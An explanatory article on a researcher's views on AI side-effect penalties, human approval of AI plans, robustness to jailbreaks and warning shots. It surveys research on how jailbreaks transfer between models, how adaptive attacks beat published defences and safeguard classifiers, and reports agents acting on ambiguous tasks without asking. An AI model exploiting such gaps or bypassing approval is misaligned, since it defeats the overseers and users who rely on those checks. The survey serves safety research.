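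Experiments also suggest that a dominant penalty can keep an agent from learning what would allow the penalty to be relaxed. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues instead started with a light penalty and gradually raised its weight from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty early on chooses to do nothing. *RLVP* (2026) found that training on a penalty alone, with no reward for the task, reduced task success to zero in every run. A very cautious agent would need to learn what is safe from something other than its own trial and error.

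Schimpf's other suggestion was that people sign off on high-impact actions. Lindner and colleagues had proposed something similar, treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer. Schimpf noted that such approval depends on people understanding the consequences of both acting and not acting. Another commenter proposed that an AI stop and consult a supervisor whenever its objectives conflict. Schimpf replied that almost every decision involves a trade-off, so people would end up making nearly all of them. To Schimpf, the idea seemed more promising for a system that makes only a few decisions.

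The commenter then suggested that the AI could learn to predict the supervisor's answers and act alone when confident enough. Schimpf doubted that anyone could set the threshold, because confidence depends on the number of options. An AI might give each of two equally good plans a probability of 50%, and each of ten a probability of 10%, while being just as sure that each plan is acceptable. This is a fair objection to measuring confidence by the probability of an action, but it is weaker if the AI separately estimates whether the supervisor would approve each plan.

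Asking permission also requires the AI to notice when it should ask. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the instructions told the models to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous. On ambiguous tasks, the models still went ahead 38.8% of the time without asking.

### Side-effect research since the post

Some recent work still uses the older designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares Q-values with those of doing nothing at each step, but penalises only decreases. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen features of their environment and penalises changes to the others, measured from the starting state. That baseline is simple, but it can penalise an agent for changes the agent did not cause.

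For each task, *Task Success Is Not Enough* specifies which changes the user has authorised and counts all others as side effects, instead of measuring impact. This approach works for calendars and support tickets, where the list of authorised changes is short. Writing that list would be much harder for an AGI with open-ended tasks, and the approach would not permit the unforeseen drastic actions that Schimpf and Fluri want to allow.

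*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises an objection that the post missed, which is that future tasks and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options, and these may differ from those of the people around it. An agent could keep all its options and still leave somebody else worse off. The paper proposes limiting harm to others first and letting the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit. If breaking the vase crossed the limit, no reward for the shortcut would justify it.

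## Why does Schimpf think robustness matters for alignment, and what else have they argued?

On 18 January 2024, while living on the Long-Term Future Fund grant, Schimpf published *The Case for Robustness* on their blog. It gives eight reasons for alignment researchers to care about robustness, most in one or two sentences. Schimpf also posted the list on LessWrong as *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment*, where they thanked Fluri for feedback and called the list unfinished. They had been thinking about the subject for about half a year.

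Schimpf objected that most popular robustness papers deal with short-term problems, such as those of self-driving cars. Schimpf also disagreed with people who dismiss robustness because it looks unsolvable, because benchmark results are good, or because more capable models supposedly won't be fooled.

### What robustness research tries to do

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model fail. If an image classifier $f$ correctly gives image $x$ the label $y$, an adversarial example is a slightly changed image with

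$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where the second condition limits the size of the change $\delta$. For language models, the best-known counterpart is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. An attack transfers if an input made to fool one model also fools another.

In adversarial training, developers search for such inputs themselves and train the model on them:

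$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $L$ measures the model's error and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. In practice the search finds only some of the bad inputs, so the model may stay vulnerable to others.

A certified defence instead proves that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. One such method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the top two answers come up with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the answer is safe against any change of Euclidean length below

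$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is about 0.64. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is less than half of one of the usual 256 brightness levels. The guarantee is real but narrow, and it has no obvious equivalent for language, where one changed word can reverse a sentence and a complete rewording can leave its meaning intact.

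### Security failures

Three of the eight reasons concern security. The most straightforward is that a jailbreak could lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on somebody else's computer. Schimpf argues by analogy that AI developers should treat this as a crucial threat because IT security does. The analogy is good for an AI agent that can run programs but weak for a chatbot that can only produce text.

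Schimpf also worries that people will fail to manage the complexity of larger systems that contain AI, especially where other AIs may be hostile. They don't say how this would happen, though the problem resembles one from their aircraft work, in which several gliders learn at once.

The third reason is based on a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Schimpf thinks this may come true if language models keep getting more capable while staying vulnerable. This conjecture assumes that a lack of expertise is what stops people from causing mass harm, but materials or equipment may be harder to obtain. Robustness to jailbreaks would also do little to prevent misuse of models with downloadable weights, since users can retrain them to stop refusing requests.

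### Failures that models share

Schimpf expects attacks to keep transferring between language models because few text collections are as large as the internet. Models trained on much the same text may pick up the same "non-robust" features, patterns that usually predict the right answer but that an attacker can manipulate. Schimpf offers this only as a plausible explanation.

Later evidence partly supports Schimpf's explanation. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested 20 open-weight models and found that attacks transferred more easily between models that represented ordinary prompts in similar ways. Shared training text is only one possible cause of that similarity. However, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that the kind of automated attack Schimpf had in mind did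 not transfer consistently.

People may share some of these weaknesses. Schimpf cites evidence that humans react to images made to fool groups of computer-vision models, and suggests that somebody could use this to create "super-stimuli", inputs with an unnaturally strong effect on people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered photographs and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People picked the image altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even though neither photograph showed one. The experiment is good evidence that people react to such images, but a small bias in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than control over what someone believes or does, so super-stimuli remain speculation.

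### Fixes and tests

Schimpf's main technical complaint is that nobody has a way to address the cause of these failures at scale. Certified methods can handle small, bounded changes. For everything else, developers have methods such as adversarial training, which Schimpf thinks helps with the symptoms.

Schimpf was right that size alone does not make language models robust, contrary to the optimistic view that greater capability will solve the problem. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. Larger models did learn from fewer adversarial examples, but at every size studied, extra computing power helped attackers more than defenders. The trends suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage in much larger models, so size combined with training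 might still make models robust.

Another reply is to put safeguards around the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic added separate systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. On automated tests, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a later public challenge, four participants got through all eight levels. The classifiers are a large practical improvement that doesn't require understanding why jailbreaks work.

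How much protection several safeguards provide together depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three, but if all three miss the same attacks, 10% do. Even at 0.1%, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer also needs to notice and stop people who keep trying.

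Schimpf's point about testing is partly a matter of logic: failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that there are none. If 10,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about

$$\frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

A service that answers 100 million such prompts a day could still fail on 30,000 of them. An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, so the limit is a poor guide to how a deliberate attack would fare. Schimpf adds that people had jailbroken language models with patterns of meaning that no automated search had found, and infers that researchers may not even know how to test for robustness.

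This claim has held up best. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences with methods adapted to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences had done well on benchmarks largely because the attacks used to test them were weak.

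### Good values in a model that can be tricked

In the argument most directly related to alignment, Schimpf suggests that if an AI can be made to misbehave badly and enough depends on it, sharing human values the rest of the time may not help. Similarly, an honest bank clerk who believes a forged letter can still empty somebody's account.

Robustness matters more when a single failure can do more damage before anyone steps in. A company can limit that damage by restricting what an AI can do, just as a bank limits how much one clerk can transfer. Schimpf's argument applies most to systems that act quickly, hold broad permissions and run in many copies, since the same trick might fool every copy.

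A personal blog post, *The Hammer and the Nuke*, goes further and argues that robustness is necessary but not sufficient for alignment. It treats the AGI itself as the adversary, a powerful optimiser that may find the gaps in whatever its designers specified, whereas Schimpf writes mainly about outside attackers and hostile systems. The necessity claim seems too strong if it means that nobody can ever trick the system, because people can be tricked too and institutions still manage to rely on them. Resistance to manipulation could also make a model with the wrong goals harder to correct.

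### Would a warning shot change anything?

Schimpf's other views on alignment are in forum comments, most of them from 2022. One discussion concerned warning shots, alarming events that stop short of catastrophe and might lead people to take AI risk seriously. In October 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing under the forum name So8res (2022), argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* that they would have little effect on governments. He pointed out that even after COVID killed millions, governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He argued that few people profit from that research, whereas the economic pressure to continue developing AI is enormous.

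Schimpf replied that governments had behaved consistently if they believed that no warning shot had been fired. The official account was that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, so a ban on laboratory work would have contradicted it. Another commenter pointed out that people would find excuses for an AI accident too, for example that the company's chief executive was evil. Schimpf agreed, and proposed studying how people had interpreted such events in other fields, so that people would recognise an AI warning shot. Schimpf did not think a warning shot would change much at the time, but was "somewhat hopeful" that governments struggled to see and target a problem rather than to act on it.

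Rob Bensinger, another participant, had a good answer to the first part. Governments were also neglecting vaccine development, which protects against both natural and engineered viruses, so belief in a natural origin cannot explain everything they failed to do. A case from the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* also counts against Schimpf's hope, because somebody in government had seen the problem and that was not enough. The Biden administration's original Build Back Better plan included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but the money later dropped out of the plan. According to one commenter, supporters had enough influence to get the money onto the agenda but not enough to protect it from competing interests.

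Other commenters there pointed to threats on which governments did act, including the Y2K bug and asteroids. These cases make Soares's pessimism less certain, though tracking asteroids doesn't threaten anyone's profits. Several people on LessWrong also thought governments were the wrong audience, and that a warning shot might do more to change how AI companies behave.

Others also support Schimpf's practical suggestion of preparing for the interpretation of such events. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists conditions for an effective warning shot, including that it come early enough, make an impression, happen suddenly and be unexpected. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* finds that almost no one is working on how to prepare for one, and identifies ambiguous events as particularly worth preparing for.

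### Can people approve an AI's plans?

Schimpf objected under the side-effects post that an AI's confidence in a plan depends on how many other good plans it has. They thought confidence made sense as a trigger for acting alone only when one option clearly stood out, which they considered rare for a capable system.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) discusses choices in which neither option is better and they are not equally good either. Choosing between a treatment that prolongs life and one that makes it more comfortable may be hard in this way. A weighted sum of the two aims cannot represent this, because it always scores one treatment higher or gives both the same score. If the scores are equal, a slight improvement to either treatment puts it ahead, whereas a patient may find the choice just as hard as before. Wang argues that agents built on multi-objective optimisation cannot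 identify such cases, and that keeping a human in the loop is insufficient in many settings. Schimpf feared that an AI would pass too many decisions to people, and on Wang's account it may also fail to identify which ones it should pass on.

Even if the AI asks at the right moment, Schimpf noted, a person may not be able to understand its plan. They connected this problem with interpretability, predictability, and research on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. The commenter who had proposed consulting a human supervisor agreed that the problem was important and harder than it had first seemed, and asked which outcomes would count as relevant.

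Bellot, Richens and Everitt, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, put a version of this problem into mathematics in 2025. They assume that an agent is competent and chooses actions by its own causal model of the world, and ask what an observer can infer about its choices in new conditions. The answer comes as bounds on the difference in expected utility between two actions:

$$\ell \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid b] \;\le\; u$$

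If $u$ is below zero, action $a$ is certainly worse than $b$, and the observer can rule it out. Suppose a delivery robot has worked only in dry weather and a flood comes. If the bounds for the bridge compared with the ferry are $-0.5$ and $-0.1$, the robot won't take the bridge. If they are $-0.3$ and $0.4$, its past behaviour doesn't show which it will choose.

The bounds are tight, so an observer cannot improve on them without more data or further assumptions. They become looser if the agent is only approximately competent, and tighter if the observer knows something about how the agent makes decisions. Looking inside a system could supply that knowledge, which supports Schimpf's link between oversight and interpretability. Even so, a person could predict exactly which plan an AI will choose and still not foresee the plan's effects on the world.

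### Surprises and the pace of AI

In May 2022, DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. In the discussion that followed, Schimpf thought the important trend was that networks were forgetting less of one skill while learning another. They accepted that separate systems still seemed better for now, but noted that DeepMind had used far less computing power than the largest language models needed. More training or faster hardware might therefore bring surprises that would change people's estimates of when advanced AI will arrive.

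Schimpf's reason for expecting surprises was that they had not foreseen double descent or grokking. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and only much later begins to handle new cases well. In double descent, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises near the size at which it can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. A simple case is linear regression on random Gaussian inputs with $n$ examples, $p$ parameters and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The part of the error caused by noise is

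$$\sigma^2\frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\text{ for } p < n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\text{ for } p > n+1$$

With 100 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, it rises from about 1 at 50 parameters to 10 at 90 and 98 at 98 parameters. Beyond the peak, it drops to about 11 at 110 parameters and 0.1 at 1,000.

Another commenter answered that surprises could also slow progress, and that these two had made almost no difference to the best systems. Schimpf, who said they did not work on giant language models, asked whether double descent wasn't what people were seeing in them. The commenter thought not, because developers did not train these models until they fit all their data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Schimpf's example was therefore probably a poor one, but the commenter accepted a weaker form of the general point, agreeing that possible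 surprises should widen a forecast at both ends, which is different from expecting AI sooner.

### Safety research that does not speed up AI

Schimpf also commented on a list of ideas, apparently in spring 2022, and suggested adding the agenda of Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who wanted safety work that does not also advance capabilities. Schimpf was "quite partial to this idea" and thought it would effectively slow AI development too. That is doubtful, because a researcher who avoids capabilities work slows development only if they would otherwise have done that work, and then only a little.

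Critics of this approach reply that the two kinds of work are almost inseparable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made language models better behaved and far more useful as products. Adversarial training for robustness often makes a model slightly worse on ordinary inputs, so it is unlikely to lead to greater capability. But a model that attackers cannot easily hijack is easier to sell and safer to give wide permissions, which could speed up its deployment.
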